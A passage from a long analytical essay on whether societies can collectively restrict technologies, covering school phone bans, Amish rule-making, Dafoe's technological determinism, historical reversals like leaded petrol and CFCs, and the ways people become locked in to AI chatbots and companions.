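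Veramendi also made the first attempt to measure the pact's effect on children. He compared 329 English primary schools, where at least a fifth of families had signed the pact, with similar schools where fewer than one in twenty had. After the movement began in February 2024, the share of pupils whom schools recorded as having social, emotional or mental health needs ended up 8 per cent, or 2.9 pupils per 1,000, lower than expected from the comparison schools. Disability benefit claims for children with psychiatric conditions, which a government department decides, were 6 per cent lower in the same areas. The fall was larger among children aged 5 to 10 than among those aged 11 to 15, most of whom already had phones. Recorded depression among adults did not change, so a general improvement in those neighbourhoods is an unlikely explanation.

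Phones probably do not account for all of this. Nationally, about four in ten children aged 8 and 9 own a smartphone. If a fifth of families signed and would otherwise have bought phones at that rate, the pact kept phones from only 8 in 100 children of that age, and from fewer of the younger ones. For phones to explain an effect of this size, many families who had not signed would also have had to delay buying them, as they did at Cunningham Hill. The timing also fits poorly, because benefit claims were already 4 per cent lower on average in 2024, although parents could not sign the pact until that September.

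Families at the high-uptake schools were also much better off. Veramendi matched schools on income and earlier needs, but matching cannot rule out that attentive parents were changing other things at home. When he reran the analysis as if the movement had begun in 2022, he still found a fall in benefit claims about 40 per cent as large as his main estimate, though it could be chance. He found no such false effect in the school records. A stricter comparison, between behavioural and developmental conditions in the same area, reduced the estimated fall in claims from 3.0 to 1.7 per 1,000 children.

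### Phones at school

A school can bind every pupil to a rule and punish those who break it, which a pledge cannot do. As recently as 2018, American schools mostly left phone rules to individual teachers. *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) reports that 35 states had adopted laws or policies on phones in schools by late 2025, 22 of them that year. The number of states has since passed 40.

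Three large American studies have measured the effects of school phone bans. David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a Florida district that banned phones for the whole school day (reported in Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025). *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) examined schools across the country that made pupils seal their phones in lockable pouches. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) also studied pouches, but followed individual pupils' scores. The last column of the table converts the results into the number of places a pupil in the middle of a group of 1,000 would gain.

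| Study | What it compared | Places gained in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Figlio and Özek | Schools in one district where pupils had used phones a lot or a little before the ban | 6, in the second year |
| Allcott and colleagues | Schools that adopted pouches by 2025 and similar schools that did not | About 0, and at most 3; about 9 in high schools |
| Burland and colleagues | 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools, some with pouches | 3 or 4 a year |

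The findings of the two national studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Thomas Kane, who led the work by Burland and colleagues, points out that a pouch costs about $25 while tutoring costs thousands of dollars per pupil. Barshay (2026) replies in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* that statisticians usually call an effect ten times as large quite small. The main dispute is over whether the gains accumulate over time. Ten years at 3 or 4 places would be worth having, but Thomas Dee, one of Allcott's co-authors, told ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) that he would not extrapolate from such small estimates over so few years. His own study cannot settle the question because many of its schools had only just adopted pouches.

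Kane's Center for Education Policy Research also announced, in *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year*, that phones in school "may account for half" of the decline in American scores since 2013. The yearly gain from strict bans is about half the yearly loss before the pandemic, but that does not establish what caused the loss. Researchers also suspect other causes, including educational software and weaker accountability for schools.

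Pupils' phone use at school appears to have fallen under the ban, despite the weak results. Teachers in schools with pouches said the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Phone signals from school grounds, including those from adults' phones and phones that nobody was using, fell by about 30 per cent by the third year. Some pupils cheat by locking up an old phone or a phone-shaped rock, and others may have switched to distractions on their laptops.

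In the study by Allcott and colleagues, suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the first year of using phone pouches and then fell back. Students' wellbeing dropped by 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second year after that it was 0.16 above what it would otherwise have been. That is nearly twice the gain adults reported after four weeks without Facebook. The wellbeing figures come from the minority of schools that use one company's surveys, and few schools have had pouches long enough to show the later rise. The study found no clear change in attendance, online bullying or students' own reports of their attention in class.

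Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford (2026) that wellbeing may rise because students talk and play games at lunch when every phone is away. If so, pouches give pupils for seven hours what the students in the TikTok experiment wanted for a month, a break that everyone takes at once so that nobody misses out. Before pouches are introduced, however, pupils tend to oppose them. On a scale from −1 to 1, American parents rated their support for pouches at 0.37, and their children rated theirs at −0.35.

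Results from other countries are just as mixed. Phone bans in Norwegian middle schools left average grades and mental health unchanged, but girls' grades rose, fewer girls sought psychological care and bullying fell. A Swedish study found no effect on grades. A British one found no benefit to mental health, and Veramendi notes that pupils' total daily screen time hardly changed.

### Leaving Twitter

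Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Many users who disliked the change announced that they were leaving, and researchers could track their departure because most of their posts were public.

Jiahui He and colleagues tracked about 136,000 Twitter users who opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of separately run servers without advertising or a ranked feed. On average, only about 6 per cent of the accounts each person followed on Twitter had also moved. Many people kept posting on both networks. Lucio La Cava and colleagues studied about 75,000 people who moved and found that the decision spread through Twitter communities much as an infection would. It spread fastest where people publicly committed to moving and shared a strong identity. It spread more slowly in close-knit communities, perhaps because their members had more to lose if only some of them went.

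Mastodon's monthly active users peaked at about 2.5 million in December 2022 and fell to about 1.4 million within two months. It is hard to say how many of those who left returned to Twitter, because most had never closed their accounts there.

Bluesky, a newer network much like the old Twitter, did better. Dorian Quelle and colleagues followed about 300,000 academics and found that 18 per cent had moved there by early 2025. People tended to move shortly after the accounts they read had moved, and cared much less about where their own readers were. Those who rebuilt more of their old network on Bluesky stayed more active. Bluesky made this easier with "starter packs", lists that let a newcomer follow dozens of people in a field with one click. Even so, most of the academics had not moved, although they share conferences, journals and often political views.

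### How an Amish district decides

The Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, are the best-known example of a community that chooses its technology. According to the New Atlantis essay *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, they judge each new device by whether it fits the Ordnung, their rule of life. Different Amish communities reach different decisions. The essay borrows its word for such choices, "Amistics", from a novel by Neal Stephenson, who thought that all cultures make them, often without noticing.

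An Amish church district usually has 20 to 40 families, few enough to worship in one another's homes. It chooses its ministers by lot from members the congregation has nominated. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to review the Ordnung, the district's rules, and say whether they accept it. A serious disagreement can delay communion. Often a member has already tried a new device, so the others have seen how it affects a household.

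The resulting rules can look inconsistent to outsiders. Many districts forbid members to own a car but let them hire a driver, because a family with its own car could easily live and work far from its neighbours. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the church ruled against telephones in the home around 1910, and the dispute contributed to a split. The church later allowed neighbours to share a telephone in a shed, where it could not interrupt a meal.

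The Amish may excommunicate and shun a member who breaks the rules and refuses to change, and even relatives then limit their contact. This applies only to people who chose baptism, usually around the age of 20, so they have agreed to it in a way that no Facebook user agreed to a ranked feed. But the penalty works because a person who left would lose most of the people they know. This is also a form of lock-in, and it can be harsh for someone who has come to doubt the rules.

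Smartphones are harder for the Amish to restrict than cars were, because a phone is easier to hide from neighbours and members who run businesses have good reasons to want one.

### What a small group cannot reach

Small groups meet Ostrom's conditions more easily, and shared aims reduce the need for punishment. Pledges have no penalty and have spread furthest among well-off parents who already agreed with one another. A school can include families who would never have signed a pledge.

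Each of these groups also has limited reach. A school's rule applies only during the school day. A primary-school class breaks up at 11, when English children move to larger schools that take pupils from several primary schools. Nationally, 89 per cent of children own a smartphone by that age. The Cunningham Hill families will then have to find new allies among parents who made no such agreement.

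Schools, families and groups of users cannot redesign the product. Amish workshops take the electric motor out of a saw or a drill and fit one that runs on compressed air, but nobody outside Meta can take the ranking out of Instagram. People who left Twitter for Mastodon got a different kind of feed because programmers had already built one. Parents who agree to delay giving their children smartphones can also create a market for an alternative, since a few thousand of them are enough customers for a phone that only calls and texts.

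## Does competition rule out collective choice, and what do past reversals show?

An Amish district can refuse a machine without risking conquest by neighbours who accept it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs work on safety and governance at the AI developer Google DeepMind, thinks that few societies in history have had that security, and that competition has therefore decided much of what people think they chose. He made the argument in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it, and explained it again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation.

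### How competition narrows the options

An old reply to determinism is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe accepts this, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed, other groups can ignore it for a while, but eventually they must copy it or lose resources to the first group, even if nobody wants this outcome.

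A group can refuse a technology for generations before the refusal becomes dangerous, because competitive pressure can build slowly. If the adopters' economy grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it takes about 70 years to double in relative size and about 210 years to become eight times as large.

Dafoe describes selection at several levels. One person can decide what to build in a shed, but spreading the invention takes money, which brings economic competition. A whole way of life also has to survive its armed neighbours and its natural environment. People often anticipate these pressures and reject options they expect to fail, much as engineers use a wind tunnel to reject a bad wing. Dafoe concedes that this makes the theory hard to test, because a government that fears its rivals and one that simply admires military strength may buy the same weapons.

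Dafoe argued in 2015 that the argument holds better at some scales than at others. Researchers who study a single workshop or laboratory tend to find people making choices, while those who compare civilisations over centuries tend to find the same trends everywhere. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon before anybody can explain why. The mechanism he proposes works only if the technology gives its users an advantage that matters to their rivals, and if rivals can reach those who refuse it.

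Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its housing around the threat of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, but thinks that warnings about national security still influence domestic politics. As an example, he said that Britain kept its local electricity systems until their cost became excessive around the Second World War. Parliament in fact ordered a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the weakness of small power stations, but the example still suits his theory.

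### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's main test is Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family, which took power in the early 1600s, brought gunmaking under central control. In Dafoe's account, it paid the smiths not to make guns until they had forgotten how. Then in 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade, and promised to return with more. A new government took power in 1868 and set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan could keep to its choice only as long as stronger countries left it alone.

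Historians doubt the story, made famous by Noel Perrin's 1979 book, that Japan gave up the gun. Villagers kept guns to drive off wild boar, and in some domains they had more than the samurai did. The gunsmith Kunitomo Ikkansai was building air guns around 1819. Japanese makers did stop improving military firearms, but the country had no large war between 1638 and the 1860s, so few people wanted better ones. The Tokugawa had already defeated their rivals at home, and the sea kept most foreign ones away. Japan is therefore good evidence that the pressure to improve weapons eases when competition does, but not that a society can deliberately renounce a weapon.

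Outside threats also left room for different responses. According to Koyama (2018), Japan answered Western pressure with state building and modernisation, while China's response was more limited. *Guns and Government* (2017), which compares Japan with Europe, suggests that the case for gunpowder as the main cause of change is popular partly because it is simpler than its critics' account, which involves many causes.

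### Bicycles, castings and tomatoes

Competition could settle whether people adopt a technology and still leave open what form it takes. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) separates these two choices. After a company wins permission for a power line, for example, people can still argue about its route. Like Collingridge, Winner thought people have the most choice when a technology first appears, but he paid more attention to who holds power at that stage.

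One of his cases is a Chicago factory that made reaping machines. In the 1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines that produced worse castings at a higher cost than skilled workers had. McCormick wanted to get rid of the workers' union, and by the time he abandoned the machines three years later, the union was gone. A firm can evidently choose a technology for reasons other than efficiency, though Dafoe might reply that it could not do so for long.

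The mechanical tomato harvester fits both views. It saved Californian growers about $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it paid only on large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. A small grower could do little about this. But University of California researchers had developed the machine, and the university, a public institution, could have put that effort into something that suited small farms.

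*The social construction of facts and artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) goes further than Winner by treating technologies as the product of negotiation between social groups. Its main example is the bicycle. John Dunlop thought his air-filled tyre was the best cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration and few people liked the tyre's look. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, people accepted the tyre because it was faster. This shows that people had to settle what the tyre was for. It also supports Dafoe's argument, since a tyre that wins races spreads through competition.

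Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that this approach tends to treat the groups as equals. It does not explain why one group's idea of a good design prevails, and it can miss groups that had no part in the design process. Facebook's users, for example, were a relevant group in 2012, but only the company could change the feed.

### The trouble with calling a technology inevitable

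Some critics care less about whether determinism is true than about how it excuses people from asking who is introducing a technology. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) objects that AI is entering healthcare, policing and finance with little democratic oversight, as if nobody had decided to put it there. It also criticizes some of the industry's opponents for thinking reform is futile.

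In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such beliefs in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." That may have been a good forecast, but coming from the chair it was also a signal to other senators. If each of them expects the rest to do nothing, none has a reason to work on a bill.

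Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony that AI is unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both claims can be true if competition means that rules in one country merely move the work to another, but whether that happens needs evidence in each case.

Dafoe replies to these critics that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste effort on changes that the system resists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) grants that determinism helps identify hard limits, such as the energy a machine needs, but argues that it understates the influence of institutions and organised groups. Both sides accept that some technologies are easier to change than others. Several countries have changed technologies that were already part of everyday life.

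### Lead in petrol

In 1923 American companies began to sell petrol with a lead additive that stops engines from knocking. The next year five workers at a Standard Oil refinery had convulsions and died. Even so, almost all petrol sold anywhere contained lead until the 1970s.

The United States began to move away from leaded petrol in 1975, when most new cars started to have catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so filling stations had to stock unleaded fuel. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5, and in January 1986 to 0.1. A full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, although the end of lead solder in food cans also contributed.

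The substitute was petrol that refiners had processed further. The agency estimated the refiners' extra cost for 1986 at about $600 million, less than a cent per gallon, which they could largely pass on to drivers. There were a few hundred refineries but only four American makers of the additive, so officials could compare what refiners reported using with what the makers had sold. Drivers were much harder to police. In the early 1980s, more than one in ten drivers whose cars had a catalytic converter used leaded petrol anyway because it was cheaper.

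Refiners could trade lead rights, so a small refinery that could not yet afford new equipment could buy rights from one that no longer needed them. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, found that trading and saving these rights cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. *Leading the Charge* gives a political reason for the programme's success. Refiners had a good chance of getting the rules relaxed in the early 1980s, but those that had already invested in unleaded petrol did not want rivals to escape the expense, so competition between firms helped to keep the rules in place.

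Other countries followed at very different speeds. Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol, ran out in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths. Less than 20 years earlier, 117 countries were still using it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports the UN environment agency's estimate that ending its use prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Some of the delay was deliberate. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

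The competitive pressure Dafoe describes was weak here. Cutting lead cost refiners an extra 0.01 per cent or so of the American economy in 1986, so a country could hardly overtake its rivals by keeping lead in its petrol.

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production over about ten years, and they soon tightened this to a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. World output fell from more than a million tonnes a year to almost nothing.

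A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could have taken over the CFC market. The negotiators therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also included an assurance contract, under which the treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so that no country had to act alone.

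Few companies made CFCs. There were five in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market. DuPont resisted regulation for years, then supported an international limit in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, which cost more than CFCs. Manufacturers and their customers paid for much of the change, and since 1991 richer countries have put more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones comply.

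Members report their own production and could easily falsify the figures if nobody measured the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and emissions fell again within about two years.

The gases that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap a great deal of heat, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut them too.

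### Smoke in Irish pubs

On 29 March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban. The share who had noticed people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98 to 5 per cent, and the share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 per cent.

The law applied to employers, including about 10,000 pubs, and did not require tobacco companies to change anything. Smokers could still smoke outside, though they bore most of the inconvenience. Inspectors could visit, and publicans who tolerated smoking risked a fine of up to €3,000, so they had a reason to enforce the rule. Publicans expected to lose customers, and the volume of bar sales did fall by 4.4 per cent in 2004, but it had fallen by almost as much the year before.

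A pub in Ireland that banned smoking on its own in 2003 might have lost its smokers to the pub next door. A national law removed that risk except near the border with Northern Ireland, where pubs allowed smoking until 2007.

### Dutch streets

Traffic killed almost 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1972, the worst year on record, and many of the dead were children. Parents founded a campaign called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"), and the oil crisis of 1973 gave the government another reason to reduce driving. In 1976 Dutch law recognised the *woonerf*, a residential street where people may walk and play across the full width and cars must go at walking pace. In 1977 the city of Groningen divided its centre into four sectors. Drivers had to use the ring road to get from one sector to another, while cyclists could ride straight through.

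By 2023 Dutch traffic deaths had fallen to 684 a year, but this is weak evidence that the street design made roads safer. Deaths in Britain, which rebuilt far fewer streets, also fell by almost four-fifths over the same period, thanks to seat belts, safer cars and better medical care. Cycling is a better measure, and in Amsterdam it rose from about 25 per cent of trips in 1970 to 37 per cent in 2005.

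About 900 municipalities controlled most of the streets, so one could act without waiting for the others. Most Dutch people already had a substitute for the car, the bicycle. Taxpayers paid for the building work, drivers lost speed and parking, and shopkeepers feared for their trade. Enforcement needed few police, because a planter in the road slows every car that approaches it. This is a beneficial example of Winner's point, since the towns built their decision into the street. The Dutch kept the car, however, and own roughly three times as many as in the early 1970s.

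### An attempt that failed

These four cases are famous because they succeeded, so they are little help in judging how often such attempts fail. In 1990 California required the seven largest carmakers in its market to ensure that 2 per cent of the new cars they sold there in 1998 produced no exhaust, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars. General Motors leased out just over 1,100 of its EV1 model, but the batteries were heavy, expensive and slow to charge, and few drivers would accept a car that went less than 100 miles on one charge. The state dropped the early targets in 1996. Carmakers then sued, and by 2003 California had relaxed the 10 per cent rule too. General Motors took back its cars and crushed most of them.

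California had few producers to regulate, a determined regulator and the power to impose fines, but no good substitute for petrol cars. Battery prices later fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and by 2023 just over a fifth of new cars sold in the state produced no exhaust. The mandate may have helped start the work that lowered battery prices.

Dafoe doubts that earlier investment would usually have put technology on a different path, because he thinks costs and benefits matter more than early choices. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also discusses the more modest strategy of speeding up technologies that make others safer, for example by inventing the seat belt before the car. He thinks the idea is important but difficult, since a planner must find two paths that would both work and then predict where each leads. California misjudged whether a path would work, and the governments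 that welcomed the new refrigerator gases misjudged where one would lead.

### How social media compares

| Case | Before and after | Who had to change | Substitute | Who paid | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in American petrol, 1975–1996 | Blood lead from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre | A few hundred refineries, four additive makers | More refining | Refiners and drivers | Checks on refiners' reports |
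| CFCs, 1987–2010 | Over a million tonnes a year to almost none | A few large chemical firms | Other gases and methods | Manufacturers, customers, richer countries | Trade bans and air monitoring |
| Smoking in Irish pubs, 2004 | Smokers who saw it on their last visit, from 98% to 5% | About 10,000 pubs | Smoking outside | Smokers, perhaps publicans | Inspections and fines |
| Dutch streets, from the 1970s | Amsterdam trips by bicycle, from 25% to 37% | About 900 municipalities | The bicycle | Taxpayers and drivers | The layout of the street |
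| Japanese firearms, 1600s to 1853 | No reliable count | Gunsmiths | Swords and bows | Gunsmiths; later, a country that had fallen behind | Central control, and peace |
| Electric cars in California, 1990–2003 (failed) | Target of 10% of sales, almost none sold | Seven carmakers | Battery cars that few drivers wanted | Carmakers | Fines, until the state relaxed the rule |
| Social media (Australia's under-16 law) | Children who used a restricted platform, from 85.9% to 81.5% | About ten platforms | Messaging, for contact with friends | Platforms and children | Fines, and age checks that children get round |

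Social media should be one of the easier cases, judging by the number of companies involved. Two or three firms own most of the largest platforms outside China, and a regulator can examine a feed more easily than it can visit 10,000 pubs.

Finding a substitute is a bigger problem for social media. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps milk just as cold, and DuPont could make money from the new gases. A feed that people find easier to put down earns less from advertising because they spend less time on it, so no platform has DuPont's reason to start supporting limits. Users would notice the difference too, and many would miss the old version.

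The successful rules also put the burden on whoever could most easily comply. Drivers cheated with leaded petrol when it was cheaper, but they couldn't once refiners stopped making it. Australia's law puts the duty on platforms but doesn't change the product, so a child who enters a false birthday gets the same feed as before. A rule about the feed would be harder for users to evade, although a platform could comply in name only.

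The military and economic competition that Dafoe describes explains little of the difficulty of restricting social media. A country that restricted endless feeds would not lose a war or fall behind in trade, and if the rule covered every platform, none would gain an advantage over the others. The United States and China are exceptions because the owners of the largest platforms are based there. American officials have already punished a European for regulating these platforms, so a small country might also face retaliation for its rule.

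Irish smokers were much more likely to support the smoking ban once they had lived with it, perhaps because they found that their friends still came to the pub. A survey taken before a rule takes effect may therefore underestimate how many people will come to accept it. But smokers only had to give up smoking indoors and could still spend evenings with friends, whereas a teenager who leaves Instagram may lose some contact with friends.

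## Is AI becoming as hard to change as social media?

A teenager who gives up ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, doesn't lose touch with friends, which is one of the main reasons people stay on social media against their own wishes. But AI can tie people down in other ways. Their skills and jobs can tie them to AI in general, while the history a chatbot stores about them, and sometimes their affection for it, can tie them to one company's product.

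AI has also spread faster than social media did. ChatGPT opened in November 2022 and had a billion weekly users in under four years, whereas Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion monthly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The real gap is wider, because Facebook's figure included people who came back only once a month. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites Bloomberg for a count of more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users in February.

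### What ties people to AI

A chatbot answers a tax question just as well if none of the user's friends has an account, so the network effect that Arthur's model depends on is weak for chatbots. People can also use several chatbots and compare them, which costs little because most have a free version.

People can still be at a disadvantage without AI because others use it. If most applicants for a job polish their letters with AI, someone who writes unaided may look worse than before. This resembles the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured among students, but the pressure comes from competition rather than from missing out on friends. Switching chatbots does not relieve that pressure.

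Skills may also tie people to AI without tying them much to any one brand. Knowing how to word a request carries over from one chatbot to another. But a translator who has spent five years correcting machine drafts may find it slow to start from a blank page, and a trainee who began with machine drafts may never have learned how. Typists stayed with QWERTY because they had already learned it, but these translators would stay with AI because they had lost, or never learned, the skill of working without it.

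DoNews reports that ChatGPT had more than nine million paying business users in February 2026. User counts like this are a poor guide to dependence. A firm that only gives its staff a chatbot can cancel next month, but an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI and no longer employs people to read claims would have to hire and train replacements before it could cancel.

Connecting an AI service to other software makes it harder to switch to a rival. OpenAI announced the December figures at a briefing about personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. An agent that books train tickets needs access to the user's email, calendar and bank card, and a user who switches has to grant that access again. Shared standards make switching easier. Anthropic published one for connecting AI models to other software in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted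 it the next year.

Even without agents, ChatGPT has become a habit for many people. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises an interview with the newsletter Big Technology in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. OpenAI counts a question as a search if ChatGPT looks something up on the web to answer it.

In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) worry most that stored personal history will tie users to one AI assistant. An assistant that has information about a user's health, job and family gives more useful answers, and a new one starts with nothing. They compare this with the years people spend building a following on a social network. The comparison is only partly right, because followers decide for themselves whether to move, while a chat history belongs mainly to one person, who can take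 it along if the company provides a usable copy. Data portability did little for people leaving Facebook, but it could do much more for people leaving a chatbot.

### Attachment to companions

People on social media are mostly attached to one another, but some AI users are attached to the product. In November 2026 the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

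The 33 per cent is the share of people who have tried AI companions, and it does not measure how many would miss them. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions called the relationship high quality, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7 per cent all used AI companions, about 26 of every 33 companion users would still have such a friend.

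Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots make them lonelier, or something else explains both. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social ties with AI. A badly designed rule could therefore upset many people.

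In August 2025, OpenAI replaced a model called GPT-4o. A devoted minority of users who had grown fond of the old model's manner protested, and the company restored it to paying subscribers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026. Like stored history, this kind of attachment ties people to a particular product, but a companion's character is harder to copy to a rival. An agreement among friends to leave together would not help, because the user is attached to the companion rather than staying for friends.

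### Investment in data centres

The companies building AI are also making it harder for themselves to change course. Large AI models run in data centres full of specialised chips, and these centres are expensive, take years to build and need a great deal of electricity.

These data centres have all of David Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology, most of which Facebook lacked in 2006. In this respect AI is more like nuclear power than like early social media.

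Spending on data centres makes some changes to AI harder than others. A data centre can run a chatbot that tells children to take a break as easily as one that keeps them talking. But companies need a great deal of paid use to recover the cost of large data centres, so they have a strong reason to fight any rule that would reduce that use.

| Source of lock-in | Social media | AI in late 2026 | Can a user escape it by changing company? |
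|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | Friends stay behind | Little direct effect, but pressure to keep up with others who use AI | No |
| Skills | Minor | Own skills may fade | No |
| Work | Creators' income, advertisers' campaigns | Firms reorganise around AI | Rarely |
| Connected software | Logins to other websites | Agents with access to email and payments | Yes, after reconnecting everything |
| Stored history | Posts, photographs, a trained feed | Conversations and personal details | Yes, with a usable copy |
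| Attachment | To other people | To a companion | Only by giving up the companion |
| Investment | Small at first | Data centres that are costly and slow to build | No |

### Two models of how reliance spreads

Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when people see one another relying on AI. Hila uses game theory, and Ahana Biswas of the University of Pittsburgh uses a computer simulation. Neither paper uses data about real users, so they can show how dependence might arise but not how likely it is.

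Hila describes five ways of using AI. Some people accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves. Others write jointly with the AI, check its output before using it, or check only when mistakes would have serious consequences. The least careful accept whatever the AI produces unless an error is obvious. People move between these habits as their trust changes, as they notice errors, and as checking takes more or less effort. Hila expects those who care most about how much they produce to settle on accepting the AI's output unchecked.

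The choice between checking and delegating is then a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone checked, because they could all trust shared information, but each person saves time by leaving the checking to others. To show how this could last, Hila changes Arthur's formula for the value of a technology with *n* users:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the gain from every other person who does the same. In Arthur's version, only the last term depends on *n*. In Hila's version, quality may rise at first but falls once heavy use spreads errors and weakens people's ability to spot them.

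Suppose the quality of work in some profession is 80 points when 20 per cent of members delegate and 50 points when 80 per cent do. Effort is 10 in both cases, and the value of delegating is quality divided by effort, plus 0.1 for every percentage point of members who delegate. Delegating is then worth 8 + 2 = 10 points when 20 per cent delegate and 5 + 8 = 13 points when 80 per cent do, so it becomes more attractive even though the work becomes much worse.

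This depends on *r*, which seems small for chatbots if it means an ordinary network effect. Hila's better argument for lock-in is that careful workers fall behind once most of their rivals deliver faster. That is plausible where clients cannot tell good work from bad, but less so where mistakes are found quickly. Hila accepts that this lock-in could break down if undetected errors multiplied. The paper also describes two other possible outcomes, in which a lasting minority keeps checking or institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show their sources. It does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

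Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who choose, for each of a series of tasks, whether to work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. Checking takes effort but shows them how good the AI is, while accepting an answer unchecked tends to lead them to overrate it. They can also learn from their neighbours in a network.

Learning from neighbours' experience made people's trust more alike but did not raise the average. People checked the AI's answers less when Biswas made unchecked use more appealing as more of their neighbours adopted it. With hard tasks and a poor AI, the share of tasks on which people checked fell from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent as this pressure increased. The overreliance score, which counts each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right one as a half, rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

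Biswas then tried three remedies at a moderate level of pressure, where people checked 4 per cent of the time. Making it much easier to check raised the rate only to 12 per cent. Weakening the influence of neighbours' unchecked use raised it to 17 per cent. Showing people when their neighbours had checked raised it to 100 per cent, but only because Biswas made that influence very strong. A weaker version had a partial effect. An office could try something similar by marking each document with the name of whoever checked it.

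Hila argues that people can get stuck, but in Biswas's simulation they do not. Groups that began with high trust and groups that began with low trust ended up in the same place at every level of pressure, and people would start checking again if the pressure eased. A simplified version of Biswas's equations does allow a group to get stuck, but in the full simulation people differ enough from one another to smooth out the change.

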